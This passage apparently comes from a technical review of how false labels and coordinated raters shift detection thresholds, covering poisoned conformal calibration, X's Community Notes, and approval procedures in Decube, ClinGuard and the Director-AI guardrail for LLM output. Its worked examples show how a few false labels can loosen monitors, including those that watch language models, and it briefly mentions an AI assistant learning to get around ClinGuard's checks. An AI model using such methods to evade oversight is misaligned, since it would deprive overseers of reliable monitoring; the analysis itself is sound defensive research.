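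Zargarbashi and colleagues assume an attacker who wants lower coverage, but acknowledge that a real one may want larger sets. A defence that only lowers the threshold makes a noise attack worse. With 100 confirmed attacks and a 10% limit on misses, two false reports of missed attacks lower the threshold from the tenth-lowest score to the eighth-lowest. Correcting for two flips then lowers it to the sixth-lowest.

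The guarantee is also an average over all items. If one type of break-in makes up 5% of attacks, a detector could miss every instance of it and still use only half of its 10% allowance for missed attacks. Zargarbashi and colleagues say their method also doesn't cover an attack on a subset of labels.

### Calibrating on many separate parts

Scholten and Günnemann (2024), in *Provably Reliable Conformal Prediction Sets in the Presence of Data Poisoning*, wanted a guarantee for each prediction rather than one that holds only on average. The attacker they consider can add and delete calibration items as well as flip labels.

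One method divides the calibration set into parts and calculates a separate threshold for each. It assigns each item to a part using a number computed from the item itself, such as the sum of an image's pixel values. Adding an item therefore doesn't reshuffle the others, and one corrupted item can affect only one part. A new item gets one prediction set per part, and the final set contains only the labels that enough of these sets include.

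For 90% coverage with 22 parts, a label must appear in at least 18 of the 22 sets, which is more than a simple majority. This requirement comes from a binomial count with 22 trials and a 0.9 chance of success, where 17 is the largest number that the count stays at or below no more than 10% of the time. In a detector with a single score, the rule amounts to using the 18th-lowest of the 22 thresholds.

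With 1,000 calibration images from CIFAR-10, this method reached 90.2% coverage with an average set size of 0.94. When an attacker had corrupted up to four calibration items, more than 93% of the prediction sets were guaranteed not to lose a label. With up to 15 corrupted items, more than 87% were guaranteed not to gain one. The first guarantee can cover at most four corrupted items, because a fifth could leave a label that appeared in all 22 sets in only 17, which is too few to keep it. An average size of 0.94 means that at least 6% of the prediction sets were empty, and these count toward the 93% because they have no label to lose.

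An ordinary threshold calculated from the same 1,000 images would also be hard to move. By the rank argument, four corrupted items would shift it by about four ranks, so about 0.4% of images would lose their correct label. Voting seems to add little when only the calibration labels are at risk and there are many of them.

The method is more useful when the attacker can also poison the scoring model's training data, because a rank limit doesn't help if the scores are wrong. Scholten and Günnemann train 100 classifiers on separate parts of the training data and combine their votes. The guarantee is weaker and the prediction sets are much larger. With four poisoned training items, just over 34% of sets were guaranteed not to lose a label, and the average set contained 3.18 of the ten classes.

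Small samples rule out most of this protection. Each part needs at least 1/α − 1 items, which is nine for a 10% limit, so 22 parts need at least 198. Twenty labeled items are enough for only two parts. With ten items in each, the method can guarantee that a label stays in the set after one corruption but not after two, and it can't guarantee that an attacker won't add a label to the set.

### Work since 2024

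Several later papers apply the same mathematics to an attacker who leaves the calibration labels alone and alters the items the system sees afterwards. *Robust Conformal Prediction with a Single Binary Certificate* (2025) widens the prediction sets to allow for the worst small change to each new input. Qian and Xing (2025), in *Ensuring Calibration Robustness in Split Conformal Prediction Under Adversarial Attacks*, deliberately attack the calibration items too, and find that coverage changes predictably with the attack's strength, so an operator can choose the strength that gives the desired coverage. Neither method would detect or correct a false label.

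*Conformity Breaks Conformal Prediction* (2026) shows that a threshold cautious enough to restore a coverage guarantee under attack can eliminate most of a system's automation. The system it studies acts alone on some items and escalates the rest, while an attacker puts pressure on the underlying model as it answers. Recalibrating on answers given under pressure restored 90% coverage by lowering the threshold from 0.103 to 0.009, which increased the average set from 2.4 to 3.1 of the four possible answers. The system then acted alone on 3.6% of items, compared with 44.6% before the attack.

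### How much honest thresholds vary

A threshold from a small calibration set can be well off target even if every label is correct. The 10% limit holds on average over all the calibration sets the company might have drawn, but the set it drew may have unusually high or low scores. For large populations, the false alarm rate varies across calibration sets according to a Beta(*m*, *n* + 1 − *m*) distribution, which gives these figures for a 10% limit.

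| Labels in the calibration set | Range of true false alarm rates in 90% of sets | Standard deviation | False labels needed for a shift of that size | False labels needed for outright control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1.8% to 21.6% | 6.3 points | 1 or 2 | 2 |
| 100 | 5.5% to 15.2% | 3.0 points | 3 | 10 |
| 1,000 | 8.5% to 11.6% | 0.9 points | 9 or 10 | 100 |

Samaraweera and Shekhar (2026), in *Detection-Efficient Watermarking for Vision-Language Agents via Risk-Constrained Strength Allocation*, studied watermarks, which are hidden statistical patterns that a model leaves in its text so that a detector can recognise it later. They used 200 texts without a watermark to set a threshold for a 5% false positive rate, then measured the actual rate on 800 others. Over 20 random splits of the same 1,000 texts, the rate averaged 4.84% but ranged from about 2.4% to 8.6%, with a standard deviation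 of 1.82 points. Chance alone predicts a standard deviation of about 1.7 points for samples of those sizes, so it can account for most of the variation.

The share of watermarked texts that the detector caught also varied, averaging 78% with a standard deviation of about five points. Samaraweera and Shekhar recommend that operators report this variation alongside the target rate and recalibrate on representative traffic.

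An operator can guard against an unlucky sample by requiring more evidence before accepting a threshold. *ShiftGuard* (Gogulapati, 2026) did this for an image classifier that either accepts its own answer or abstains. It considered 315 combinations of score, threshold and calibration size, and accepted a threshold only with 95% confidence that its error rate was below the target, after correcting for the number of combinations. With 1,000 calibration images and a 5% target, the classifier using the best score answered 84.8% of test images and got 2.05% of those wrong. With 250 images, two of the five scores had no threshold that qualified. The study covers one classifier and one dataset, but any such test has to leave a wide margin when there are few labels.

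That margin, meant to allow for honest variation, can also let an attacker suppress the system's answers with two false labels in 250. Under Gogulapati's rule, a threshold qualifies for the 5% target if it accepts at least 171 calibration images with no errors among them. One error raises the requirement to 220 images, and two errors raise it to 263, which is more than the 250 available. Suppose an attacker gets two correct answers marked as errors, both among those the score ranks as most reliable. Every usable threshold would accept both, so none would qualify, and the system would abstain on everything.

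### Ten labels to set a threshold, two to misset it

Operators often calibrate thresholds on small samples because they work well enough. Guo, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Just Ask Jev*, tested a commercial model, Jev, that estimates the probability that a text contains a particular failure, such as a chatbot flattering its user. They measured its decisions with F1, a score between 0 and 1 that combines precision and recall. With the threshold at 0.5, the median F1 across their benchmarks was 0.706. Fitting the threshold to ten labelled items raised it to 0.793, which was three-quarters of the improvement from cross-validation, which used about half of each benchmark's labels at a time and raised it to 0.822.

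However, the improvement came from benchmarks with unvalidated labels, mostly from four where Jev ranked items well but gave them low probabilities. On benchmarks with validated labels, a threshold fitted to ten items lowered F1 by 0.025. Some of the gain may therefore reflect agreement with faulty labels, a weakness that colluders can exploit.

Suppose ten items score 0.9, 0.8, 0.6, 0.4, 0.35, 0.3, 0.2, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1, and the first four are real failures. A threshold of 0.4 separates them perfectly, so F1 is 1. If two colluders label the items at 0.6 and 0.4 harmless, the best threshold rises to 0.8. F1 measured against the altered labels is still 1, but the system now misses half of the real failures.

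Comparing the new threshold with the previous one is an unreliable way to detect such a jump. With a 10% limit and 20 honest labels in each batch, the difference between the false alarm rates of two successive thresholds has a standard deviation of about nine percentage points, and two colluders can shift the rate by at most about ten.

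## Community Notes and raters who coordinate to block notes

X (formerly Twitter) lets volunteers write short notes that correct or add context to posts, and other volunteers rate them. An algorithm turns the ratings into a score, and X shows a note to everyone only if it scores above 0.40. As in most spam filters, the threshold is fixed but people's ratings change the score, so an attacker can achieve the same effect as moving the threshold by manipulating the ratings.

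Suppression here means that a helpful note stays hidden. Noise would mean that X shows many unhelpful ones.

### How X scores a note

X looks for notes that people who usually disagree with each other find helpful, because a plain vote count would leave the decision to whichever political camp had more raters. In Asterisk's *The Making of Community Notes*, Jay Baxter, who works on the system at X, argues that people who have often disagreed tend to agree that a note is helpful only when it is accurate.

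Truong, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation*, describe the model behind this. If rater *u* judges note *n*, the predicted rating is

r̂ = μ + i_u + i_n + f_u · f_n.

- μ is the general tendency of all raters to call notes helpful.
- i_u is the leniency of this rater.
- i_n is the helpfulness of this note.
- f_u and f_n are the biases of the rater and the note. Their product is positive if both lean the same way and negative if they lean opposite ways.

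An actual rating *r* is 1 for "helpful", 0.5 for "somewhat helpful" and 0 for "not helpful". The algorithm looks for values that bring the predictions close to the actual ratings without growing large themselves. It minimises the sum, over all ratings, of

(r − r̂)² + 0.15(i_u² + i_n² + μ²) + 0.03(f_u² + f_n²).

A large helpfulness value adds five times as much to this sum as an equally large bias value. According to the online explainer *Community Notes by X*, the algorithm therefore attributes as much of the ratings as it can to bias and counts only the remainder as helpfulness. It infers which raters lean left or right from their rating histories alone. X publishes a note if its helpfulness i_n is above 0.40 and its bias f_n is between −0.5 and 0.5.

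Suppose a note's raters each have a bias of −0.4 or +0.4 and average leniency. *Gaming Consensus* (Selvam, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) uses 0.17 for both μ and the average rater's leniency. The predicted rating before considering the note is therefore 0.34, and a "helpful" rating is 0.66 higher. With the raters' values held fixed, finding the note's two values amounts to plotting each rating's difference from 0.34 against the rater's bias and fitting a line. The slope is the note's bias, and the line's height at zero bias is the note's helpfulness.

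| Ratings on the invented note | Helpfulness | Size of bias | Shown? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 "helpful" from each side | 0.57 | 0 | yes |
| 40 "helpful" from one side, none from the other | 0.34 | 0.68 | no |
| 18 "helpful" and 2 "not helpful" from each side | 0.49 | 0 | yes |
| The same 40, plus 6 "not helpful" from one side | 0.39 | 0.20 | no |

Forty unanimous supporters from one side can't get the note published, because the algorithm attributes much of their support to bias. But six opponents from one side can block a note that 90% of the other raters found helpful. If the opponents were spread over both sides, five would be enough. Requiring agreement across sides makes it hard for one side to publish a note alone, but offers almost no protection against one side blocking a note.

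When both sides rate alike, the invented note needs more than 80% "helpful" ratings to pass 0.40. If honest raters call it helpful with probability *p*, colluders who always rate it "not helpful" block it by supplying at least 1 − 0.8/*p* of its ratings. That share is 20% if every honest rater calls the note helpful, 11% if 90% do, and 6% if 85% do. The critical share in the invented alert system was 12.5%.

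Selvam and colleagues show that the line-drawing can also raise a note's helpfulness score because someone rated it "not helpful", though they think this is rare. If all existing raters sit on one side and like the note, a "not helpful" rating from someone further out on the same side can tilt the line so that its height at zero rises, which raises the score.

### The safeguards around the score

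According to *Contributor helpfulness scores*, part of X's Community Notes documentation, a note receives no verdict until it has five ratings, and a person's ratings don't count until they have made ten. For their ratings to count, people who have written notes must also have at least five notes rated Helpful for each one rated Not Helpful.

The documentation also describes a filter on raters. X scores the notes, compares each rater's past ratings with the verdicts, and then scores the notes again using only the raters who agreed with the verdicts often enough. A rater's score is

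(s − 10a) / t,

where *t* is the number of ratings that count for this purpose, *s* is how many of them matched the final verdict, and *a* is the number of notes the rater called helpful although others had marked them as harassment or abuse. The score must be at least 0.66, so a rater with 30 counted ratings and no such notes needs 20 matches. A rating counts only if the rater made it within 48 hours of the note's creation and before the first verdict. This stops people from improving their record by copying known results.

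X has since added further checks. X changed its documentation in March 2025 to say that every note that qualifies for publication waits at least 30 minutes for more ratings. A statistical model can extend the wait to 180 minutes if it predicts that the note will lose its Helpful verdict, and one of the signals it uses is whether the ratings arrived in bursts. Selvam and colleagues list four more:

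- X looks for groups of accounts whose ratings are suspiciously similar. It can drop their ratings, or recompute the scores without them to see which notes change.
- It recalculates each note's score without the most active 0.1% of raters, and a note that scores too low on this test must gather more ratings.
- A published note needs at least four "helpful" ratings from raters on each side of zero bias, so at least eight in all.
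- X compares a note's overall score with its score among contributors whom X itself asked for a rating. If the two differ too much, X does not publish the note.

Nearly all of these checks can only delay or prevent a note's publication. They defend against colluders who want to publish a bad note, and X added the last one for that purpose. Only the search for similar accounts and the filter on raters seem likely to help against colluders who want to hide a good note. X could use its sample of invited raters to find notes that they rate much more highly than the public does, but Selvam and colleagues describe comparing the two groups' ratings only as a way to block publication.

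### A simulation of dishonest raters

No one outside X knows which real raters are dishonest, so Truong and colleagues ran X's published code on simulated ratings. They gave every rater a true leniency and bias, and every note a true helpfulness and bias, then generated ratings from these values with a little randomness. Each dataset contained 20,000 notes, 10,750 raters and about 1.84 million ratings, an average of 92 per note. The numbers of ratings per note and per rater, and the proportions of "helpful" and "not helpful" ratings, followed the pattern in X's real data.

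They report two main error rates. The suppression rate is the share of truly helpful notes that the algorithm does not publish. The pollution rate is the share of published notes that are not truly helpful.

In an easy first test, 2,000 honest raters each judged all 2,000 notes. The algorithm suppressed 1.3% of the helpful notes, and 7% of the notes it published were unhelpful. It did much worse with realistically sparse ratings, even though every rater was still honest. In the most favourable realistic setting, both rates were between 30% and 40%. The algorithm suppressed more than 40% of helpful notes under most other conditions, and more than 80% when raters varied widely in leniency.

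They then made some raters dishonest. These raters judged unhelpful notes normally, but when a note deserved publication and they found it helpful, they rated it unhelpful. The raters did not coordinate. Once about 12% of all raters did this consistently, the algorithm stopped working, with both error rates at 100%. When the dishonest raters reversed only about 70% of such ratings, the same failure required a little over 20% of raters.

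The pollution rate reached 100% because the algorithm stopped publishing helpful notes, while the proportion of unhelpful notes that it published by mistake barely changed. The few notes still published on X were therefore all unhelpful.

In a second experiment, the dishonest raters cooperated. They reversed their ratings only on helpful notes that leaned one way, as supporters of a party might to protect their side's posts from correction.

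| | No colluders | About 20% colluders |
|---|---|---|
| Targeted notes that the algorithm publishes | about 20% | about 1% |
| Targeted helpful notes that it suppresses | 30–40% | 100% |
| Suppression of other helpful notes | 30–40% | unchanged |

The suppression rates for the two groups of notes began to diverge at about 5% colluders. At 25%, the few targeted notes that the algorithm still published averaged 55% lower in true helpfulness than notes that deserved publication.

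The critical share also depends on how honest raters behave. Truong and colleagues found that the share of colluders needed to suppress 90% of the targeted notes ranged from 5% to 19%. The algorithm was hardest to manipulate when raters were not polarised and ignored which way notes leaned. It was easier to manipulate when raters preferred notes from either their own side or the other side. These values are close to the 6% to 20% calculated above for a single note, although that calculation leaves out the filter and most of the variation among raters and notes.

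### Why the rater filter stops working

The filter should have removed these raters, since they were wrong about every note they attacked. It did remove nearly all of them when there were few, but it stopped once they made up about 12% of raters, the same share at which the algorithm broke down.

The filter checks whether raters agree with verdicts that are based on their own ratings. Enough dishonest ratings change the verdicts until the dishonest raters agree with them. Those raters then pass the filter and their ratings count in the second round of scoring, while the honest raters seem to be the ones who disagree. The centroid detector's moving centre was a similar weakness.

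X's documented rules suggest another reason. A rating counts towards a rater's record only if the note eventually gets a Helpful or Not Helpful verdict. Selvam and colleagues found that 88% of the notes in X's data up to January 2025 had neither verdict and were still marked "Needs More Ratings". If colluders keep a helpful note in that category, their false ratings therefore don't count against their records.

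Suppose a colluder has 30 counted ratings on ordinary notes, 25 of which matched the verdict, and also rates ten helpful notes unhelpful. If X publishes all ten, the colluder has 25 matches out of 40, or 62.5%, and X drops their ratings. If the group keeps just three of the ten unpublished, those three don't count, so the colluder has 25 matches out of 37, or 67.6%, and X keeps their ratings. If the group blocks all ten, the colluder's match rate is 83%. If the notes score low enough to be rated Not Helpful, the false ratings count as correct.

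In Truong and colleagues' experiments with cooperating raters, most of the raters the filter removed were honest, even when it also caught many of the colluders. Switching the filter off made little difference to the error rates.

Truong and colleagues suggest watching for raters who undervalue notes that X has published, but that again depends on the verdicts. They also suggest watching for a sudden fall in the publication rate of notes that lean one way. In their simulation the rate fell from 20% to 1%, which an operator would easily notice. But the operator has to know which way each note leans, and the algorithm's own estimates of bias become unreliable during an attack. They conclude that someone has to establish a note's bias by other means.

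### What the simulation leaves out

Truong and colleagues had not published the study in a journal by March 2026. Its ratings are simulated, and some of its assumptions make manipulation look easier than it is. The simulated colluders know exactly which notes deserve publication, whereas real ones would have to guess. The ratings also have no text or tags. According to the page for the simulation code, osome-iu's *Vulnerabilities of X's Community Notes to rater bias and manipulation*, the team tested only the core algorithm, and the parts of X's system that use a note's topic or raters' comments could not apply. The test therefore can't show how many colluders X's full system would catch.

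X's data from June 2025 contained 1,153,498 raters, so 5% is about 58,000 raters and 12% is about 138,000. But many raters rate only rarely, so a smaller group of busy accounts could supply the same share of ratings.

Other assumptions probably make the algorithm look better than it is. The simulated raters do not choose which notes to judge, except in the tests of preference for one side, so the colluders are spread thinly over all 20,000 notes. On X, raters choose their notes, so a group can send all its members to one note. Truong and colleagues also gave raters and notes a single dimension of bias because X's algorithm uses only one. Real people disagree along other lines too, such as race, age or income, which a single number can't represent.

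The exact 12% figure is less certain than the figure of about 20% because it comes from a single simulated dataset for each combination of settings, while Truong and colleagues averaged the results for cooperating raters over 100 datasets.

An attack's added effect is harder to measure when the algorithm hides many helpful notes even with only honest raters. In the most favourable realistic setting, colluders raise suppression from 30–40% to 100%. Where the algorithm already hides 80% of helpful notes, they can raise it by at most 20 percentage points. The suppression rates with honest raters resemble what happens on X. Truong and colleagues cite one analysis in which 74% of misleading posts that had accurate notes never displayed them, and another in which X published 8.3% of all submitted notes.

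### X's case, and its own test

Those publication rates are low partly because the algorithm needs strong evidence before it publishes a note. A wrong note under a popular post would damage trust in all the others. Selvam and colleagues cite studies that found notes slow the spread of misinformation and increase people's trust in fact-checking. Requiring agreement across sides also defeats the simplest attack, in which one group of accounts casts many votes.

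X also publishes its algorithm and data so that anyone can check them, which lets attackers study the system too. Truong and colleagues could run their experiments only because X publishes both, and they point out that Meta and TikTok, which have similar programmes, publish neither.

*Gaming Consensus* is the closest thing to a response from X. Four of its seven authors work on Community Notes at X's parent company, xAI, and the first author is a former intern there. It mentions the simulations by Truong and colleagues as parallel work but does not repeat or dispute them. It examines the opposite attack, in which a group tries to get a poor note published. The group's accounts first build rating histories that make them appear to hold differing views, then all support the same note.

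Selvam and colleagues tested this offline on X's real data. For each note less than two weeks old, they calculated how many extra ratings would lift its score above 0.40. Among notes scoring below the median of 0.24, between 7.0% and 10.7% needed fewer than ten extra ratings, depending on how extreme the added raters could be. Among all notes below 0.40, 27% to 32% needed fewer than ten. No note scoring below −0.05, the level at which X rates notes Not Helpful, could be lifted above 0.40 with fewer than ten. They point out that the same method, reversed, would lower the score of a note that X is already showing.

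Such an attack would cost an estimated $30, nearly all of it for ten phone numbers at $3 a month, because each account needs a verified number. If X asked a random 1% of contributors to rate each note and relied on their answers, an attacker would need about 100 times as many accounts, at a cost of about $3,000. X followed this reasoning when it introduced the check against invited raters, before the paper came out.

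The estimate covers only the core algorithm, so X's other checks would raise it, especially for a group that attacked many notes with the same accounts. But the researchers used a simple search to choose which ratings to add, and they say a better search might need fewer ratings. X was involved and has access to the details of its own system, but nobody independent has yet measured how well the new check works.

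### Why a few ratings protect a single note poorly

The minimum of five ratings stops two or three friends from deciding a note's verdict on their own, but it doesn't limit the share of ratings that one group can supply. Colluders who make up a tiny fraction of a million raters may still be a large part of the people who rate a particular note.

Honest raters call the hypothetical note helpful 90% of the time, and the number of colluders needed to block it grows with the number of honest ratings.

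| Honest ratings on the note | Colluders needed, spread over both sides |
|---|---|
| 20 | 3 |
| 100 | 13 |
| 300 | 38 |

That is about one colluder for every eight honest raters, so requiring 100 ratings would protect the note much better than requiring five. Limits on reports per user, which help spam filters, would not help here because each account can rate a note only once.

X's actual calculation makes notes with few ratings even easier to block. According to Selvam and colleagues, X bases the penalty on large values on the average number of ratings per note rather than on the note's own number. In their data the average was about 69, so a note with only 20 ratings is pulled towards zero much more strongly than an average one. By a rough calculation, two "not helpful" ratings would then be enough to block the invented note after 20 unanimous "helpful" ones, instead of the five that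 the simple formula gives. This pull stops a handful of supporters from publishing a note, but it is another safeguard that also helps people who want to block one.

A higher minimum would also delay notes. Truong and colleagues cite an average delay of 26 hours before X publishes a note, by which time most posts are past their peak of attention. People who want to hide a note may therefore only need to delay it. Selvam and colleagues add that X locks a note's status after two weeks, so a note that colluders block for that long stays unpublished.

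### Evidence of coordination on X

Some groups have openly asked their followers to vote down notes. CJR's *Get Noted* (2025) reports on Shadow of Ezra, a Telegram channel with more than 160,000 subscribers and an account of the same name on X. In March 2025, the X account posted that Jacqueline Kennedy had used "vitamin B" as a code for methamphetamine. A note refuting the claim was rated Helpful about three hours after it was proposed. The channel then asked its subscribers to rate the note as not helpful, and about 24 hours later the note lost its Helpful status. Journalists at Columbia University's Tow Center found at least twenty similar appeals by Shadow of Ezra and one other channel. X did not respond to their request for comment.

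The timing fits a successful attack but does not prove one. Selvam and colleagues explain that a published note attracts many new raters, which causes some notes to lose their status without any organised campaign. It is unknown how many of the channel's subscribers could rate notes or how many did. X publishes every rating, so a researcher could look for a burst of "not helpful" ratings after the appeal and check how those raters had judged other notes.

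X's rules for admitting contributors are a weak defence against coordinated campaigns to block notes. An X representative told Canadian parliamentarians (testimony on openparliament.ca) that a contributor needs an account at least six months old and a verified phone number, and that X admits applicants in a random order each week. These rules make it slower and more expensive to create accounts for an attack, but a popular channel can call on followers who already have accounts and who may sincerely believe the note is wrong.

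Honest disagreement among raters can hide a note as thoroughly as coordination can. In June 2026, a false claim spread on X that Spencer Pratt, a candidate for mayor of Los Angeles, had received none of the 24,000 votes in a batch of ballots. DiResta, in *Why X's Community Notes is Struggling to Factcheck the LA Mayoral Election*, reports that contributors wrote about fifty notes to correct it and that X published none of them because the raters did not agree. A group that wanted those notes hidden would not have needed to act, and outsiders could not have told from the outcome whether one had.

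Meta's Oversight Board, which advises the company on its content rules, says in its opinion *Community Notes* that the design of Meta's version of the system assumes a diverse set of contributors who rate in good faith. It recommends that Meta initially leave out countries with a history of large-scale disinformation networks, until data show that its safeguards work against them. The Board also doubts that a single measure of disagreement fits countries divided by religion, language and caste as well as politics. There, raters whom the algorithm places on opposite sides might belong to the same majority, and the system could publish a note that harms a minority because they agree on it.

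## Threshold changes that a person must approve

In the worked example, the approver learned almost nothing from the labels behind a proposal and needed 77 independent labels. Real systems differ in how much evidence they give an approver, and some have no approver. X's algorithm, for example, decides a note's status without the human approval that manual promotion requires.

### A slider that works from the next scan

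Decube's software monitors a company's data. It learns a normal range for each quantity, such as the number of rows a table receives, and reports an incident when a new value falls outside that range. Decube's *Incident model feedback* explains how users adjust the range. A user who thinks an incident was a false alarm clicks thumbs-down. On monitors that set their own range, this reveals a slider from −5 (fewest alerts) to +5 (most alerts). The new setting takes effect at the next scan.

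The slider sets the share of ordinary values that the range should contain, which is 90% at the default, 99% at −5 and 80% at +5. Suppose the number of rows a table receives each day is normally distributed, with a mean of 10,000 and a standard deviation of 500. At the default setting, the monitor reports any count below about 9,180 or above 10,820. At −5, it reports only counts below about 8,710 or above 11,290. If someone deleted 1,000 rows from an average day's data, the monitor would report it at the default setting but not at −5.

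One person can make this change while responding to a single incident. Decube documents no approval step, minimum label count or check for false feedback. The slider's range limits the total change, but one user can move it straight to either end. Users reach the slider through an incident, and a monitor that someone has made less sensitive raises fewer incidents, so colleagues have fewer chances to reset it. This may be an acceptable risk where only a company's own staff have accounts and a missed fault delays a report. It would be much harder to justify for a monitor that guards against theft.

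### Shadow mode and independent reviewers in ClinGuard

*ClinGuard* (Wu, Nagori and colleagues, 2026) proposes a much slower procedure for hospitals. ClinGuard is a layer of rules that checks an AI assistant's proposed actions, such as sending a patient's referral to a nursing facility, before they happen. It can approve an action, return it for revision, block it or pass it to a person.

Some of these checks use a threshold. When ClinGuard has to work out from written notes whether a patient is unstable, a separate program gives an answer with a confidence score between 0 and 1. If the score is below 0.9, ClinGuard treats the answer as unknown and does not approve the action on its own. Lowering the threshold therefore makes ClinGuard intervene less often.

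Feedback comes from clinicians who override ClinGuard's decisions. If they do so too often, the hospital follows a six-step procedure to recalibrate the threshold, usually to loosen it.

1. The system runs in shadow mode at the cautious default of 0.9. It records every verdict and carries out no action.
2. The hospital collects enough cases to estimate how often the system escalates needlessly and how often it misses something. Wu and colleagues suggest a few hundred for each pathway (a type of task) and hospital unit. They call this a working minimum, not a validated sample size.
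3. Clinicians who did not write the pathway judge a sample with extra cases near the threshold. Their judgements become the reference standard, and the hospital keeps any disagreements as a sign that the rule is unclear.
4. The pathway's owner picks a threshold that balances needless escalations against misses, and records the reasons.
5. After a review, the system starts proposing live actions, each of which a person must approve. If overrides or other signs of alert fatigue pass a set limit, the threshold returns to shadow mode and needs new judgements before it goes live again.
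6. A new pathway, set of policies or AI model invalidates the calibration, and the hospital repeats it.

Staff who override valid warnings can therefore start a recalibration, but they don't choose the new threshold. In Decube's design, by contrast, the person who complains also sets the threshold.

Shadow mode also provides labels that alerting tools normally never get. The system records every case, so reviewers can judge those just above the threshold, which it would not have escalated, as well as those just below. However, a few hundred cases may include few that needed a person's attention. If 30 of 300 did and the system escalated all 30, the true miss rate could still be as high as 9.5%, at 95% confidence.

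In ClinGuard, each threshold also has a declared range, and the registry that stores the settings rejects values outside it. Changes within the range need approval from a safety and operations board. As in the worked example, a fixed range limits total drift, but a wide range offers little protection.

Before a change takes effect, the hospital replays stored cases under the new setting. Someone must review each case that the change would newly block, and a named person must approve each case that it would newly allow. The approver therefore sees where the system would stop intervening, which the labels behind an ordinary proposal don't show.

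Wu and colleagues consider reviewers who trust the software too readily and an AI assistant that learns to get around the checks, but not staff who give false labels. When the system escalates an unclear case, the handler's decision is added to the calibration set. A colluder who handles many escalations could corrupt that set with false labels unless the independent clinicians judge the same cases again.

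The procedure is still only a specification, with its thresholds at their defaults. Wu and colleagues plan a trial at Duke University's hospitals, but so far they have tested only how fast the system runs and how well its checks catch deliberate faults, such as an invented policy number or an out-of-date patient record. The checks caught 91.1% of 1,000 altered proposals based on synthetic patients and 87.4% of 500 based on real patient records. No proposal passed all the checks, so the tests don't show how approval would work.

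The check for missing documents fired on all 200 unaltered synthetic proposals because the records lacked a form that the policy required. Staff at a hospital with the same gap would probably override many of these warnings. If the hospital counted those overrides with all the others, it might loosen a confidence threshold unrelated to the missing form.

### From corrections to a proposal in Director-AI

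Director-AI, an open-source tool, scores how well source documents support a language model's answers and can block answers that score below a threshold. Its developer, ANULUM, built it for internal research and now also offers it commercially, according to ANULUM's *Real-time LLM hallucination guardrail*. An attacker who wants the tool to miss false answers has to lower the threshold.

Reviewers record their verdict on an answer next to the tool's. In the example in ANULUM's *Online Calibration*, the tool approved a statement that customers have 60 days to claim a refund, and the reviewer rejected it because the policy allows 30. After 20 records, the software can recommend a threshold. According to ANULUM's *Feature Depth Assessment*, the project's audit of its own code in April 2026, the software tries 91 thresholds between 0.05 and 0.95 and picks the one with the highest balanced accuracy,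 which is the average of the share of good answers it lets through and the share of bad answers it stops.

Balanced accuracy gives each label in the smaller group more weight, so a single false label can have a large effect. Suppose reviewers have judged 32 answers. The two bad ones score 0.20 and 0.30 and the 30 good ones all score above 0.40, so a threshold of 0.35 separates them. A colluder then marks one of the good answers, which scored 0.62, as bad.

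- At 0.35, the tool now appears to stop only two of three bad answers. It lets through all the good ones, so its balanced accuracy is 83.3%.
- At 0.63, it appears to stop all three. If 20 of the other 29 good answers score above 0.63, it lets through 69% of them, and its balanced accuracy is 84.5%.

The software would recommend 0.63, which blocks a third of the good answers.

This recommendation doesn't take effect automatically. ANULUM's *Self-Improving Guard Loop* describes how the operator turns reviewed feedback into a formal proposal. The example proposal raises the threshold from 0.55 to 0.58, with a confidence interval of 0.51 to 0.61, and includes a rollback identifier, which names the settings to restore if the change goes wrong. By default, the software rejects proposals based on fewer than 32 reviewed items or with an interval wider than 0.1, and every item must identify its reviewer.

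A person then approves the proposal, and the software attaches an approval identifier. The "release" command then only hands the approved proposal to a separate program that the operator controls. The running threshold stays the same until that program applies the change.

The limit on the interval's width could stop the attack that uses one false label. Suppose the operator estimates the interval by repeatedly drawing 32 labels at random from the 32 available, with repeats allowed. About 36% of these samples leave out the false label, and in most of them the best threshold returns to about 0.35, so the interval would be much wider than 0.1 and the software would refuse the proposal. But if a group mislabels many answers with similar scores, nearly every sample contains some of them, and the interval can be narrow but centred on the wrong threshold. Whoever makes the proposal also supplies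 the interval, and ANULUM's documentation doesn't specify how to calculate it.

The error rates can also look more certain than they are. In ANULUM's example, three false positives in 50 reviews give a rate of 6%, with a printed 95% range of 1.8% to 10.2%. The Wilson method named in the documentation gives a wider range, 2.1% to 16.2%.

For privacy, the summary attached to a proposal leaves out the questions and answers. It lists the reviewers, the number of labels of each kind and references to the items, so the approver must look up the items to judge whether the labels are right. ANULUM documents no minimum number of reviewers, no limit on each reviewer's share, no cap on how far the threshold may move and no rule against reviewers approving the change.

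ANULUM does consider attackers in an optional automatic mode, which moves thresholds without approval when the pattern of recent decisions changes. Its *Recursive Meta-Guard* describes a policy meant to keep hostile traffic from steering this mode. By default, the policy blocks a threshold change if one customer accounts for more than half of the recent decisions, one prompt accounts for more than 40%, or fewer than 20% of the decisions have labels.

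These limits are loose compared with the critical share of 12.5% in the worked example. The limit on customers also applies to decisions rather than labels. In a window of 256 decisions, 52 labels satisfy the 20% rule. A customer with 52 decisions, about a fifth of the traffic, could supply all of those labels.

ANULUM's audit lists software tests of the calibrator with an empty database, with only false positives and with mixed errors, but none with dishonest reviewers.

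### What careful maintainers let through

Manual promotion relies on people to refuse bad changes. The best evidence on how people handle such changes over many years comes from Dhananjeyan and Kumaran's study of SigmaHQ, a public collection of security rules. Its maintainers added exceptions far more often than they removed them.

The study covers 8,234 revisions that altered what a rule detects. Dhananjeyan and Kumaran counted a revision as a suppression if it lengthened the rule's list of exceptions without making the rule watch for anything new. One of them then judged a sample by hand, without seeing the maintainers' explanations. He could decide 58 of the flagged revisions and confirmed 48 of them as suppressions. At that rate, about 1,360 of the 1,642 additions the study counted were true suppressions.

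In a typical case from November 2021, a maintainer changed a rule that detects programs reading the part of Windows memory that holds passwords. The maintainer added one line to an existing list so that the rule would ignore a Windows program that was causing false alarms. Nearly a third of the suppressions were made this way, and a comparison of the rules' structure would not detect them.

Maintainers usually had a reason for suppressions. Words such as "false positive" or "noisy" appear in 30.9% of the commit messages that could be matched to suppressions, compared with 3.0% for revisions that left the balance of exceptions unchanged. But the exceptions accumulated, and 86% of the 559 rules whose exceptions ever changed ended up narrower than they began.

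Most exceptions stayed in force for years. About half of the removals came within six months, and maintainers almost never removed an exception after two years. They were no quicker to reconsider an exception when the rule was the only one in the collection that covered a particular attack technique. Dhananjeyan and Kumaran suggest that an exception removes the alerts that would have prompted someone to review it, though they did not test that explanation.

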